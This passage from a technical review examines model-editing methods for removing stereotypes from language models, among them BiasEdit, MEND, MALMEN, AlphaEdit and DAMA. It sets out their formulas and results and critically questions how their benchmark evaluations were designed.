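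FAST is less successful on larger models. In Llama-2-7B, more than a fifth of the predictions about true statements changed.

These percentages probably rest on very few statements. The BERT scores for gender fit a test with 48 statements, since 95.83% is 46 out of 48. If so, each statement counts for about two percentage points, and FAST and ROME differ by less than one statement. PS is also a limited test of generalisation, because its sentences paraphrase stereotypes from the same collection that FAST learned from.

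Chen and colleagues tested what each loss contributed on BERT. With L_e alone, RS was 52.38 and LMS fell to 66.72, so the model lost much of its general ability along with the facts. Adding L_s1 raised RS to 92.86 and LMS to 86.93. Adding L_s2 raised RS by only three more points.

They also trained the original weights of the same layer with all three losses, which gave an RS of 52.08. This suggests that the separate network protects existing knowledge. But they trained FAST with a learning rate of 0.1, which is extremely high for pretrained weights, so the comparison is unfair if they kept that rate when training the original weights.

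### Who decides what counts as a fact?

2DAMA uses a list of words to determine which gender associations to keep. The list includes easy cases such as "mother" and "king", but it also pairs "hero" with "heroine" and "wizard" with "witch". Many English speakers would call a woman a hero, so protecting the link between "hero" and "he" could preserve a stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the line between factual and stereotypical gender associations is often vague and depends on context.

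Stereotypes also differ between countries. According to the preprint, English speakers associate "doctor" with men, while speakers of many Slavic and Baltic languages do so less or associate it with women. In 2021, women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, but 36% in the United States. An edit based on American ratings may therefore correct the wrong association in another language.

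For BiaScope, GPT-4 wrote the facts and five students checked them. Some are true because of what the words mean, such as "The countess there is my mom", and others concern reproduction. One example, "My daughter starts breast development at the age of 14", describes a single person, so it isn't a general fact. The part on race includes a claim that one blood pressure drug may work less well in Black patients, which few people would call common sense.

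Statements about averages are the hardest to classify. BiaScope counts "Females tend to live longer" as a fact to keep. It's also true that most nurses in the United States are women, so an edit that keeps the first association and removes the second needs a justification other than truth.

One possible answer is that a model may keep facts about groups but shouldn't use them to guess an individual nurse's gender. FAST's training data don't follow this rule. Chen and colleagues treat "Mom is more likely to take care of the child" as a bias to remove, although it is a claim about a group and mothers spend more time on childcare than fathers on average.

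## How does BiasEdit train a helper network to write the edits?

Xu and colleagues' method, BiasEdit, trains small networks, as FAST does, but uses them only to calculate a change to the model's existing weights. The edited model runs without these networks, at its original size, whereas FAST leaves its extra network in the model.

These helper networks, called editor networks or hypernetworks, replace the fixed formulas of ROME and MEMIT with a rule learned from examples. Xu and colleagues took the design from two methods for editing facts, MEND and MALMEN.

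### MEND: improving on the gradient

The simplest way to correct a model on one example is to fine-tune it, which means calculating the gradient of the loss with respect to W and moving W in the opposite direction. But *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit. The model may learn the new answer to one question but not to a rephrased version, and its answers to unrelated questions may change. The paper's method, MEND, trains an editor network to turn the gradient into a better update.

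An editor that took the full gradient as input would be too large. If W is a d × d matrix, its gradient has d² entries, so even a linear editor that produced only rank-one updates would need 2d³ parameters, or two trillion for d = 10,000.

MEND gets around this because the gradient for a single token has a simple structure. Let u be the key, v = W·u the value, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to v. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only through the i-th entry of v, in proportion to the j-th entry of u. The gradient is therefore a column times a row:

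∇L = δ·uᵀ

The editor only needs to read u and δ, which is 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. It returns adjusted versions, ũ and δ̃, and the new weights are

W̃ = W − α·Σ δ̃·ũᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens in the edit and α is a learned step size. Each token thus contributes a rank-one edit, as in ROME. For any other key q, that edit changes the output by −α·δ̃·(ũᵀ·q), so ũ determines which other inputs the edit affects. ROME calculates this direction as C⁻¹·u, whereas MEND learns it.

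The untrained editor returns u and δ unchanged, so training starts from ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step has four parts:

1. The editor computes an edit from a question and its new answer, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Boris Johnson".
2. The edited model answers a rephrased question, "Who is the UK PM?" The edit loss is −log P(new answer).
3. The edited model answers an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for. The locality loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the edited predictions.
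4. Gradient descent changes the editor to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. The original model's weights stay fixed.

The rephrased question in the second part is important because it rewards edits that carry over to new wording.

### MALMEN: combining many edits

MEND adds up the updates for all the tokens in a batch. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, argue that this doesn't scale, because large updates for different keys can cancel each other out.

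Updates can also overshoot when added together, as in the toy example from the discussion of ROME. "Nurse" and "librarian" each need their gender component raised by 1. The separate updates to the row are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their sum, (1.6, 0, 0.8), raises both components by 1.6, which leaves both words with a male association of 0.6. The editor can't adjust for this because it processes each token separately.

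MALMEN uses the updates only to find out how much each value should change. If the editor proposes the update Sⱼ for the key uⱼ, the intended change is dⱼ = Sⱼ·uⱼ. With the keys as the columns of U and the intended changes as the columns of D, MALMEN looks for the single update S that minimises

‖S·U − D‖² + λ·‖S‖²

The solution is

S = D·Uᵀ·(U·Uᵀ + λ·I)⁻¹

For "nurse" and "librarian", with λ close to zero, S is about (1, 0, 0.5), which raises both components by 1 as intended.

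This is almost MEMIT's formula, with λ·I in place of C₀. But C₀ comes from the keys of ordinary text and steers the update away from them, while λ·I only keeps the update small. Protecting other knowledge therefore depends mainly on what the editor learned from the locality loss.

Tan and colleagues also reduced the memory that training needs. They first calculate gradients for the edited matrices, whose size doesn't depend on the number of edits, and then pass these gradients to the editor one portion at a time. With the same editor architecture, MALMEN can edit hundreds of times as many facts as MEND.

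### BiasEdit's two losses

BiasEdit keeps this machinery and replaces the losses. Its training examples are StereoSet triplets, such as the sentence about girls and boys with "soft" (x_s), "determined" (x_a) or "fish" (x_m) in the blank. If P is the original model and P̃ the edited one, the debiasing loss is

L_d = KL[P̃(x_s) ‖ P̃(x_a)] + KL[P̃(x_a) ‖ P̃(x_s)]

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, so Xu and colleagues include both orders to treat the two sentences alike. The loss is zero when the sentences are equally likely, which means neither one is treated as the correct answer.

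The retention loss is

L_r = KL[P(x_m) ‖ P̃(x_m)]

and the editor minimises L_d + c·L_r, with c between 1 and 5.

These formulas are incomplete because KL divergence compares two probability distributions, but Xu and colleagues define P(x) as a single number, the average log probability of the tokens in a sentence.

If the losses do compare sentence probabilities, the retention loss offers limited protection. It keeps the probability of the "fish" sentence unchanged but sets no lower limit for the "soft" and "determined" sentences. An edit could make both as unlikely as the "fish" sentence, and both losses would be zero even though the model no longer gave meaningful sentences a higher probability than meaningless ones.

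### Data and settings

For gender, Xu and colleagues used 617 triplets for training, 70 for development and 253 for testing. The traits in the test triplets don't occur in the other two sets. Xu and colleagues trained each editor on gender, race and religion together, then tested it on each separately.

The edits change only the MLP output matrices in the last three blocks of GPT2-medium and Mistral 7B, the last two of Llama 3 8B and the second-to-last of Gemma 2B. Xu and colleagues tried ten combinations of blocks and reported the one with the best debiasing performance. If they chose it using the test triplets, the reported scores are somewhat too favourable.

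BiasEdit computes each edit from a batch of pairs because earlier work found that editing with one example at a time has a limited effect. Xu and colleagues tried batches of 8, 16 and 64. Training gender editors for Mistral 7B took about five hours on one GPU.

### Results

The table shows the gender results. The last column, 100 − LMS, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model did not prefer the meaningful sentence to the meaningless one.

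| Model | SS | LMS | Change in LMS | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 65.58 → 49.42 | 93.39 → 84.57 | −8.82 | 6.6% → 15.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 69.25 → 48.59 | 94.57 → 89.79 | −4.78 | 5.4% → 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 70.19 → 46.24 | 93.60 → 84.79 | −8.81 | 6.4% → 15.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.25 → 49.18 | 95.81 → 82.39 | −13.42 | 4.2% → 17.6% |

BiasEdit's stereotype scores are much closer to 50 than those of DAMA or FAST on models of similar size. But the LMS column contradicts Xu and colleagues' claim that BiasEdit has "little to no impact" on language modelling. The edited Llama 3 8B fails more than one comparison in six, four times as many as before editing. Its ICAT score still rises from 53.2 to 81.0, so ICAT alone would hide this damage.

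*EditBias*, an earlier draft of the paper, described a similar result very differently. It reported that the LMS of GPT2-medium fell by 8.97 points on gender, and concluded that editing "damages" the model's language modelling. That version was built on MEND and edited the first two blocks of GPT2-medium. The later version builds on MALMEN and edits the last three blocks. It reduced the drop in LMS from 26.36 to 5.12 points on race and from 44.81 to 1.92 on religion, but the drop on gender hardly changed.

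Xu and colleagues suggest that the edit damages a model more when the model is more biased. This fits Llama 3 8B, which had the highest SS and lost the most. But Gemma 2B lost only about half as much as Mistral 7B, although their SS was almost the same before the edit. Gemma was the only model with a single edited block, so the size of the edit may matter more than the initial bias.

Training on gender alone nearly eliminated the LMS loss in GPT2-medium, leaving a drop of 1.22 points and an SS of 49.81. It reduced the loss less in Llama 3 8B (−10.98) and slightly increased it in Gemma 2B (−5.36) and Mistral 7B (−10.55). The difference between the two kinds of training is large for GPT2-medium, although Xu and colleagues call them comparable.

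### What happens without the retention loss?

Xu and colleagues also trained editors for two models without L_r.

| Model | SS with L_r | SS without L_r | LMS with L_r | LMS without L_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 49.42 | 52.55 | 84.57 | 41.03 |
| Gemma 2B | 48.59 | 50.81 | 89.79 | 65.26 |

Without the retention loss, Gemma 2B has an almost perfect SS, but it fails more than a third of the comparisons with meaningless sentences. GPT2-medium does worse on these comparisons than the 50% expected from guessing. The retention loss clearly reduces this damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

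### Effects on other abilities

StereoSet sentences are close to what the edit changes, so a fall in LMS doesn't necessarily mean the whole model got worse. Xu and colleagues tested this with OpenBookQA (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect). The table shows accuracy before and after editing.

| Model | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | COPA |
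|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 40.40 → 40.57 | 55.00 → 55.40 | 24.80 → 24.68 |
| Gemma 2B | 46.80 → 46.48 | 62.00 → 61.85 | 62.00 → 61.09 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.20 → 82.90 | 64.25 → 62.89 | 78.00 → 77.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.80 → 78.94 | 70.00 → 65.18 | 68.00 → 67.90 |

Most of the changes are small, so "little to no impact" describes these results much better than it describes LMS. The exception is again Llama 3 8B, which lost almost five points on BoolQ. Xu and colleagues used the same phrase for general capabilities when they presented BiasEdit at NeurIPS in 2025.

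Each COPA question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT2-medium scored only about 25%, which suggests a problem with the scoring and makes the result hard to interpret.

Each score after editing is an average over six edited versions of the model, each made from a randomly chosen batch. Two of the batches cover gender, two race and two religion, so only a third of the evidence concerns gender edits.

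### Do the edits come from the test sentences?

Xu and colleagues write that BiasEdit's trained editors "produce debiasing edits on a test set", and they report averaging SS and LMS over all batch edits. A normal test of a debiased model would instead compute one edit from the training pairs, save the new weights and score them on the test pairs.

The instructions for their code are consistent with this. To run the test, Xu and colleagues tell users to enter the path of the test file, and they mention no other file that the edits could come from. For the earlier version, *EditBias* (2024), users should also use the same batch size for testing as for training. The batch size matters if each test batch produces an edit, but it would make no difference if the program only scored a finished model.

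The edits therefore almost certainly come from the test pairs. Neither the paper nor the instructions state directly whether the program scores each edit on its own batch or on the whole test set. Its own batch seems more likely, because the debiasing loss also evaluates each edit on the pairs that produced it. MEND, by contrast, evaluates its edits on rephrased questions even during training.

If BiasEdit tests each edited model on the same sentence pairs used to edit it, an SS near 50 is like a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris answering "Paris". It would show that the editor has learned a general skill, because it can balance pairs with traits it never saw in training. But the editor would still need those pairs, with labels for which sentence is stereotyped, and the score wouldn't measure whether an edited model treats other sentences more evenly.

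If the program instead scores each edit on all 253 triplets, the evidence for generalisation is much stronger, because most of the score would come from triplets that were not used in the edit. A batch of 64 would make up about a quarter of the test set, and a batch of 8 about 3%.

The 49.18 for Llama 3 8B is a score across several debiased versions of the model, not one. Depending on the batch size, 253 triplets produce about 4, 16 or 32 edits, each with its own version of the weights. Anyone using the method would have to choose one version or combine them.

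Applying the edits one after another is risky. Tan and colleagues note that editors tend to overfit to the current state of the model and so need retraining after a few updates. A later method, RLEdit, addresses this by training the editor on sequences of edits. According to *EMSEdit* (2025), RLEdit's loss at each step covers the current edit and several previous ones, which rewards the editor for keeping earlier edits intact. BiasEdit's training doesn't include such sequences.

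The same uncertainty affects the results on CrowS-Pairs. Xu and colleagues used editors trained on StereoSet, but the editors again produced their edits from the benchmark being tested. The gender score fell from 61.46 to 53.08 in GPT2-medium, from 63.54 to 52.81 in Gemma 2B, from 65.62 to 49.65 in Mistral 7B and from 62.50 to 52.39 in Llama 3 8B. This is some evidence that the editors can handle pairs in which the group changes instead of the trait, although CrowS-Pairs has no LMS to reveal damage. The paper reports 262 gender pairs, but the four scores before editing fit a test with 96 pairs and can't be simple percentages of 262.

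### Gender reversal and synonyms

Xu and colleagues ran two further tests of how robust the edits are. In the first, they reversed the gender words in the test sentences and swapped the labels, so that "Boys tend to be more determined than girls" became the stereotyped version. In the second, they replaced the traits with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table shows SS for gender before and after editing.

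| Model | Reversed gender | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 47.82 → 48.84 | 52.53 → 52.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 43.12 → 48.29 | 51.79 → 51.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46.84 → 49.37 | 48.20 → 58.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.85 → 49.37 | 45.37 → 49.19 |

On the reversed sentences, all four models moved closer to 50, but they had started at most seven points away. According to the code's instructions, users run this test by replacing the test file with the reversed one, so the edits are probably computed from the reversed sentences too. If so, the test doesn't show whether an edit computed from a sentence about girls also works for boys.

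Before editing, Llama 3 8B preferred the stereotyped trait in 72% of the original StereoSet sentences. After the genders were swapped, it still preferred the same trait in about 54% of cases (a reversed score of 45.85). Part of the preference that StereoSet measures therefore has nothing to do with gender and may only reflect how common a word like "soft" is. BiasEdit's loss removes this part too, because it makes "soft" and "determined" equally likely for girls regardless of how likely they are for boys.

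The synonym results are weaker. Xu and colleagues conclude that BiasEdit removes bias for related words in most cases, but for gender only Llama 3 8B improved. GPT2-medium and Gemma 2B started within three points of 50 and barely changed. Mistral 7B went from 48.20 to 58.17, which makes it clearly more stereotyped by this measure.

However, the Mistral figure may be a mistake. The same table lists 58.17 for Mistral's religion score after editing and for Llama 3 8B's religion score before editing. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the gender and religion tests contain different numbers of sentences.

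Even with a correct figure for Mistral, the test would have little power to detect an improvement in gender bias, because replacing the traits with synonyms already lowered the unedited models' scores from 65–73 to 45–53. Either the original scores depend heavily on the exact words, or many of the synonyms don't fit the sentences. A more informative test would compute an edit from "soft" and "determined", keep the edited weights, and score the edited model on synonyms for which the unedited model has a clear stereotype.

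### Stated limits and later work

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated BiasEdit only on sentences whose stereotyped versions are labeled. They consider text generation, such as answering questions or continuing a passage, a more appropriate test for current chat models, but found few suitable data sets. They also warn that someone could use the method to make a model more biased. Doing so would only require changing the target of the loss.

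Xu and colleagues published BiasEdit at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in May 2025. Two of them, Xin Xu and Julian McAuley, have since worked with other researchers on BiasFreeBench, which Xu and colleagues listed on their NeurIPS slide as a benchmark for reducing bias in language model responses.

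## What happens when stereotyped sentences are edited one at a time?

BiasEdit calculates each edit from a batch of sentence pairs, but a developer may find biased outputs individually and want to correct each as it appears. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested one-at-a-time editing with seven methods on LLaMA-2-7B and GPT2-XL.

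### Turning a sentence pair into an edit

A fact-editing method needs a prompt and a target, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "Paris". Yan and colleagues made prompts and targets from StereoSet pairs by splitting the less stereotyped sentence after the first mention of its subject. In one pair, a guitarist looks either "cool" (the stereotype) or "nerdy" while playing. The prompt is "The guitarist" and the target is "looked so nerdy playing for the audience". Targets average about ten tokens, compared with one or two for a fact, and in this one only "nerdy" relates to the stereotype.

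The researchers kept only pairs in which the unedited model preferred the stereotyped sentence. This left 929 pairs for LLaMA-2-7B, of which 113 concern gender and 379 concern professions. The rest concern race and religion, and the main results pool all four categories.

An edit succeeds if it makes the less stereotyped sentence the more likely of the two. The researchers left out the pairs in which the model already preferred that sentence, so success on the remaining 929 pairs starts at 0%. A model that ranked sentences at random would score 50%. A score of 100% wouldn't mean the model was balanced, because it would then prefer the less stereotyped sentence in every pair, including those left out, and its SS would be 0 instead of the ideal 50.

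Five of the methods change the weights: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and two kinds of fine-tuning on a single layer. FT has no limit on how far a weight can move, and FT-L has a strict one. The other two methods leave the weights alone:

- SERAC stores edits in an outside memory. A trained classifier checks whether a stored edit applies to the input, and if so, a second model answers instead of the main one.
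- IKE adds examples to the prompt. They show the model when to repeat the new statement, when to extend it to related wording and when to keep its old answer.

### Single edits and paraphrases

To find out whether an edit carries over to new wording, Yan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three paraphrases of each sentence. They then used two measures:

- The forward measure checks whether the edited sentence about the nerdy guitarist is more likely than all three paraphrases of the stereotyped one, such as a sentence in which he appears "very stylish".
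- The backward measure checks whether all three paraphrases of the edited sentence, such as "The guitarist appeared geeky while performing for the crowd", are more likely than all three paraphrases of the stereotyped one. All nine comparisons have to come out right.

The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B, which the researchers restored to its original state after each edit. The last column is the percentage of unrelated factual prompts for which the model's prediction did not change. The values for random ranking come from counting the possible orders of the sentences.

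| Method | Success | Forward | Backward | Unrelated predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 14.75 | 0 | 100 |
| Random ranking | 50 | 25 | 5 | – |
| FT | 40.04 | 44.03 | 1.72 | 97.25 |
| FT-L | 3.78 | 20.86 | 0 | 98.57 |
| MEND | 91.71 | 81.38 | 6.24 | 96.73 |
| ROME | 95.80 | 94.62 | 4.95 | 97.38 |
| MEMIT | 94.19 | 88.16 | 3.12 | 98.82 |
| SERAC | 99.25 | 97.95 | 2.80 | 99.62 |
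| IKE | 100 | 100 | 0 | 74.32 |

ROME and MEMIT almost always reverse the ranking of the two original sentences, with little effect on unrelated facts. Their forward scores are also high, but this adds little evidence, because an edit can score well just by making one exact sentence very likely. Their backward scores, which better test whether the edit changed what the model associates with guitarists, are close to zero.

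However, the backward measure is so strict that a model with no preference between cool and nerdy guitarists would score only about 5%. ROME's 4.95% could therefore mean that a few edits generalised fully or that many generalised partly. Reporting the share of the nine comparisons that came out right would have shown which. Evidence from BERT suggests that such edits generalise poorly. Chen and colleagues found that the model preferred 59.2% of reworded gender stereotypes before editing and 58.1% after either ROME or MEMIT.

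On GPT2-XL, success fell to 82.3% for ROME, 39.8% for MEMIT and 0% for MEND. The FT-L results are identical for the two models on every measure, which is probably a copying error.

### 929 edits in a row

Yan and colleagues then applied the edits one after another without restoring the model between edits. They left out IKE, which handles only single edits. They report that after hundreds of edits, SERAC's success rate on pairs already edited stayed near 100%, while every other method's settled at about 40%, below the 50% expected from random ranking.

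Knowledge of unrelated facts also dropped markedly after more than 32 edits with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. With FT, the model kept only 1.4% of its unrelated predictions after all 929 edits.

The next table shows the edited models' scores on four general benchmarks. Random guessing would score 25% on OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, and 50% on WinoGrande, which has two.

| Method | CrowS-Pairs | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
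|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.9 | 31.4 | 69.1 | 39.0 |
| Random choice | 50 | 25 | 50 | – |
| FT | 47.9 | 13.1 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| FT-L | 64.8 | 31.3 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 52.7 | 15.2 | 50.7 | 49.1 |
| ROME | 47.5 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| MEMIT | 42.1 | 14.9 | 50.8 | 48.6 |
| SERAC | 54.5 | 17.6 | 38.7 | 51.9 |

### Debiased or damaged?

Yan and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping the model helpful. A simpler explanation is that most of the edited models no longer work. On WinoGrande, which tests common sense, FT, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all score within one point of guessing. On OpenBookQA they do worse than guessing, so their choices must depend on something unrelated to the right answer. A model in this state would probably score near 50 on CrowS-Pairs even if editing had not corrected its stereotypes.

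MEMIT's score of 42.1 is less consistent with random choice. The target is 50, and FT, ROME and MEND all come closer to it, but Yan and colleagues call MEMIT's result the best because they treat lower scores as better. The edited model prefers the less stereotyped sentence in 58% of pairs. This could be a real effect of training on anti-stereotypes, or the edits could have damaged the model so that it favours some sentences for arbitrary reasons. LMS could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers didn't report it.

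They also suggest that removing stereotypes makes a model more truthful, because scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by about ten points. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited facts rather than stereotypes and also saw many safety scores, including TruthfulQA, improve after 100 edits, but they attribute this to severe disruption of the model's knowledge.

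FT-L left the model's abilities almost intact but changed the CrowS-Pairs score by no more than about two points. None of the five methods that change weights substantially reduced this score while preserving the model's abilities.

SERAC's losses are harder to explain, since it doesn't change the model's weights. Its classifier may have wrongly matched benchmark questions to stored edits and sent those questions to the second model. The test with unrelated facts showed little sign of this problem.

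### How many edits can a model take?

Factual edits also cause this damage. Li and colleagues applied them one at a time to Llama 2 7B and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 45.8 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. After 10,000 edits, models returned empty strings or random characters. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a gradual decline followed by a sudden collapse.

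Yan and colleagues' 929 edits are far more than the number at which ROME and MEMIT broke down in these experiments. MEND held up much better with facts than with stereotyped sentences, perhaps because the sentences have longer targets.

MEMIT was also at a disadvantage because its edits were not made in batches. LSDM, a variant of MEMIT for stereotypes, made all its changes in one batch and hardly affected the model's general ability. The results are therefore strong evidence against accumulating hundreds of separate edits, but not against editing weights in general.

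More recent methods still have this problem. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply within 50 sequential edits for every method it tested. For the methods that change weights, the final model did much better on recent edits than on early ones, which suggests that later edits had overwritten earlier ones. An average over all edited pairs, like Yan and colleagues' 40%, doesn't show this difference.

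### Do edits carry over to other kinds of bias?

While success on edited pairs fell, success on unedited pairs rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this as generalisation, and tested it by editing one kind of bias and evaluating all four. The table shows the success rates after editing only the gender pairs.

| Method | Gender (edited) | Race | Religion | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 48.7 | 33.1 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
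| MEND | 37.2 | 33.3 | 22.7 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 42.5 | 36.9 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| MEMIT | 33.6 | 35.9 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| SERAC | 98.2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 28.2 |

The rise from 0% to about 30% success on other kinds of bias may not show that the edits generalize, because disturbing the model at random would also reverse some of the rankings, up to about half of them. After MEMIT edits that targeted gender, the success rate was slightly higher on race than on gender. This pattern fits general disturbance better than it fits debiasing that transfers from gender to race.

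*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) adapts BiasEdit and other methods to target one kind of bias at a time, and reports that this can make other kinds worse.

### Editing fewer words

Most of the ten tokens in a typical target have nothing to do with the stereotype, so much of each edit is wasted or harmful. Yan and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the target, using FT as the editor:

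- The rule-based method drops the words that both sentences share at the start, along with articles, auxiliary verbs, pronouns, prepositions and punctuation. For the guitarist, this removes "looked so" and starts the target at "nerdy".
- The tracing method adds noise to the subject and keeps the five target tokens whose probability falls most.

After all 929 edits, success was 40.4% with full targets, 53.2% with tracing and 71.1% with the rule. Random ranking would give about 50%, so it can't explain the last figure, and the choice of words clearly matters. Even with the rule, the model was badly damaged. It kept only 8.9% of its unrelated predictions, up from 1.4% without the rule, and the backward score rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%.

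### Can ordinary factual edits make bias worse?

Even an edit that has nothing to do with stereotypes can change how a model describes a group. For *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built a data set of 3,516 edits to facts about people's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace and native language. In one test, they edited a person's gender in the model and checked whether it still gave the right field of work for that person. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 24% to 17% with fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND.

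This suggests that the model's information about gender and work is entangled. However, changing a person's birthplace with MEMIT lowered Llama 2's accuracy on work by 38 points, more than the 32 points lost after changing gender. Part of the effect may therefore come from changing any fact about the person. The test also doesn't show whether the wrong answers were stereotypical.

In other tests, editing facts about unrelated people often made models less confident in correct facts about Black, Jewish and East Asian people. GPT-J also became slightly less confident in correct facts about women after some edits, but in Llama 2 and two Mistral models, confidence fell more for facts about men than for facts about women.

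The clearest evidence of sexism comes from generated text. Three annotators compared GPT-J's descriptions of people before and after MEMIT edits, and found significantly more sexism after edits that changed the person's gender. One edited model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". Most of these edits changed men to women, so the study provides little evidence about the reverse. Unlike stereotype edits, these edits also gave real people a false gender, but they show that a successful edit can have side effects that testing the edited fact wouldn't reveal.

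### AlphaEdit and stereotypes

Several later methods try to make repeated edits safer. The best known is AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, designed to leave existing knowledge unchanged. If the columns of U₀ are keys from ordinary text, they find a projection P such that P·U₀ = 0. They then add Δ·P to W instead of Δ, which gives

(W + Δ·P)·U₀ = W·U₀

All the old keys keep their values, however large the edit is. To construct P, Fang and colleagues take the eigenvectors of U₀·U₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01 and project onto the space they span. DAMA's projection removes directions from a layer's output, whereas this one limits which keys an update can respond to. With new keys U₁, desired values V₁ and the keys U_p of earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimises

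‖(W + Δ·P)·U₁ − V₁‖² + ‖Δ·P‖² + ‖Δ·P·U_p‖²

The last term protects earlier edits from later ones.

After 2,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Closely related facts were only partly protected, and accuracy on them fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed these probability-based results, but after 5,000 edits the success rate was only 48–49% in all four models tested, about what chance would give. Two of the models had partly or almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, for unknown reasons. The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, and edited models wrote incoherent text, though a fault in the code may be responsible. *Moir* (2026) found that AlphaEdit also depends on the text used to estimate the old keys. With the usual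 Wikipedia sample, it reduced Qwen3's mathematics and programming scores to almost zero, but with a different sample, they stayed near their original level.

No published study appears to have tested AlphaEdit on stereotypes. Fang and colleagues used it to edit facts, and Suresh and Hariharan added tests of reading comprehension, common sense and refusal of unsafe requests. Xu and colleagues compared BiasEdit only with four older debiasing methods.

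AlphaEdit's main strength, protecting the keys found in ordinary text, could be a weakness here. Ordinary text contains many sentences about nurses, so the protected keys probably include those that carry the stereotype. In the toy example from the discussion of ROME, suppose the protected text covers the first two coordinates but not the third. The projection then reduces the key for "nurse", (1, 0, 0), to zero, so no edit can change its association with women. An edit can still bring the gender component of "librarian", (0.6, 0, 0.8), to 0, but only through the third coordinate. If we ignore the penalty on large updates, this edit also moves "hairdresser" from −0.5 to 0.75, replacing a female association with a stronger male one.

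## How far do the reported gains depend on templates and sentence pairs?

Nearly all the results so far come from tests that use templates and sentence pairs. People use language models to write letters, answer questions and screen job applicants, so it matters whether an edit still works outside these tests.

### The templates behind DAMA and 2DAMA

For DAMA, Limisiewicz and colleagues discarded five templates because they leaned strongly towards "he": "slept because", "yelled because", "yelled that", "was fired because" and "was promoted because". Removing them makes the effect of the occupation easier to see, but it also excludes the sentences in which "he" has the largest lead from both the edit and the test. The paper gives the cut-off as an average lead of 0.8%, which seems too low because the unedited LLaMA 7B still has an intercept b of 0.072 on the remaining templates, a lead of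 about seven percentage points for a neutral word.

The researchers then split the occupations into two sets and used every template with both. The test set contains every word with a clearly gendered meaning (a factual rating above 0.25 or below −0.25) and 20% of the other occupations. The edit uses the remaining 80%. For example, the edit might use "The nurse laughed because" and the test "The librarian laughed because".

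2DAMA has a similar design. If its 219 occupations are again 80% of the total, only about 55 neutral occupations remained for the test. Limisiewicz and colleagues list 11 templates, six ending in "because" and five in "that". The templates describe actions such as laughing, eating or going home, and none is about work. Both methods take their keys from the last word of the prompt, so the directions they remove from an English model all come from its state at "because" or "that".

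A low a_s on this test is good evidence that an edit, unlike MEMIT's, carries over to new occupations. The test doesn't show whether the edit carries over to new wording, such as "I asked the nurse for help, and", where the nurse is no longer the subject and the pronoun follows a different word. Limisiewicz and colleagues don't report a stricter test that also holds back some templates, for instance by computing the edit from eight of them and measuring a_s on the other three.

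DAMA's gains were much smaller on WinoBias and StereoSet, which provide some evidence on other wording. Yan and colleagues' results with paraphrases are also a reason for caution, although they edited single sentences with other methods.

### A test with natural sentences

2DAMA's translation experiments come closer to ordinary text. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested the edited model on WinoMT and on BUG, which uses naturally occurring sentences. The table shows the gaps for stereotypes (ΔS) and between men and women (ΔG) on both tests. A higher threshold t again preserves more factual gender information.

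| Language | Edit | ΔS, WinoMT | ΔS, BUG | ΔG, WinoMT | ΔG, BUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 30.5 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 32.5 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 20.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 33.6 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 27.8 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | 7.7 | −10.1 | 28.4 |
| Czech | None | 26.3 | 11.7 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 21.6 | 10.4 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
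| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.8 |

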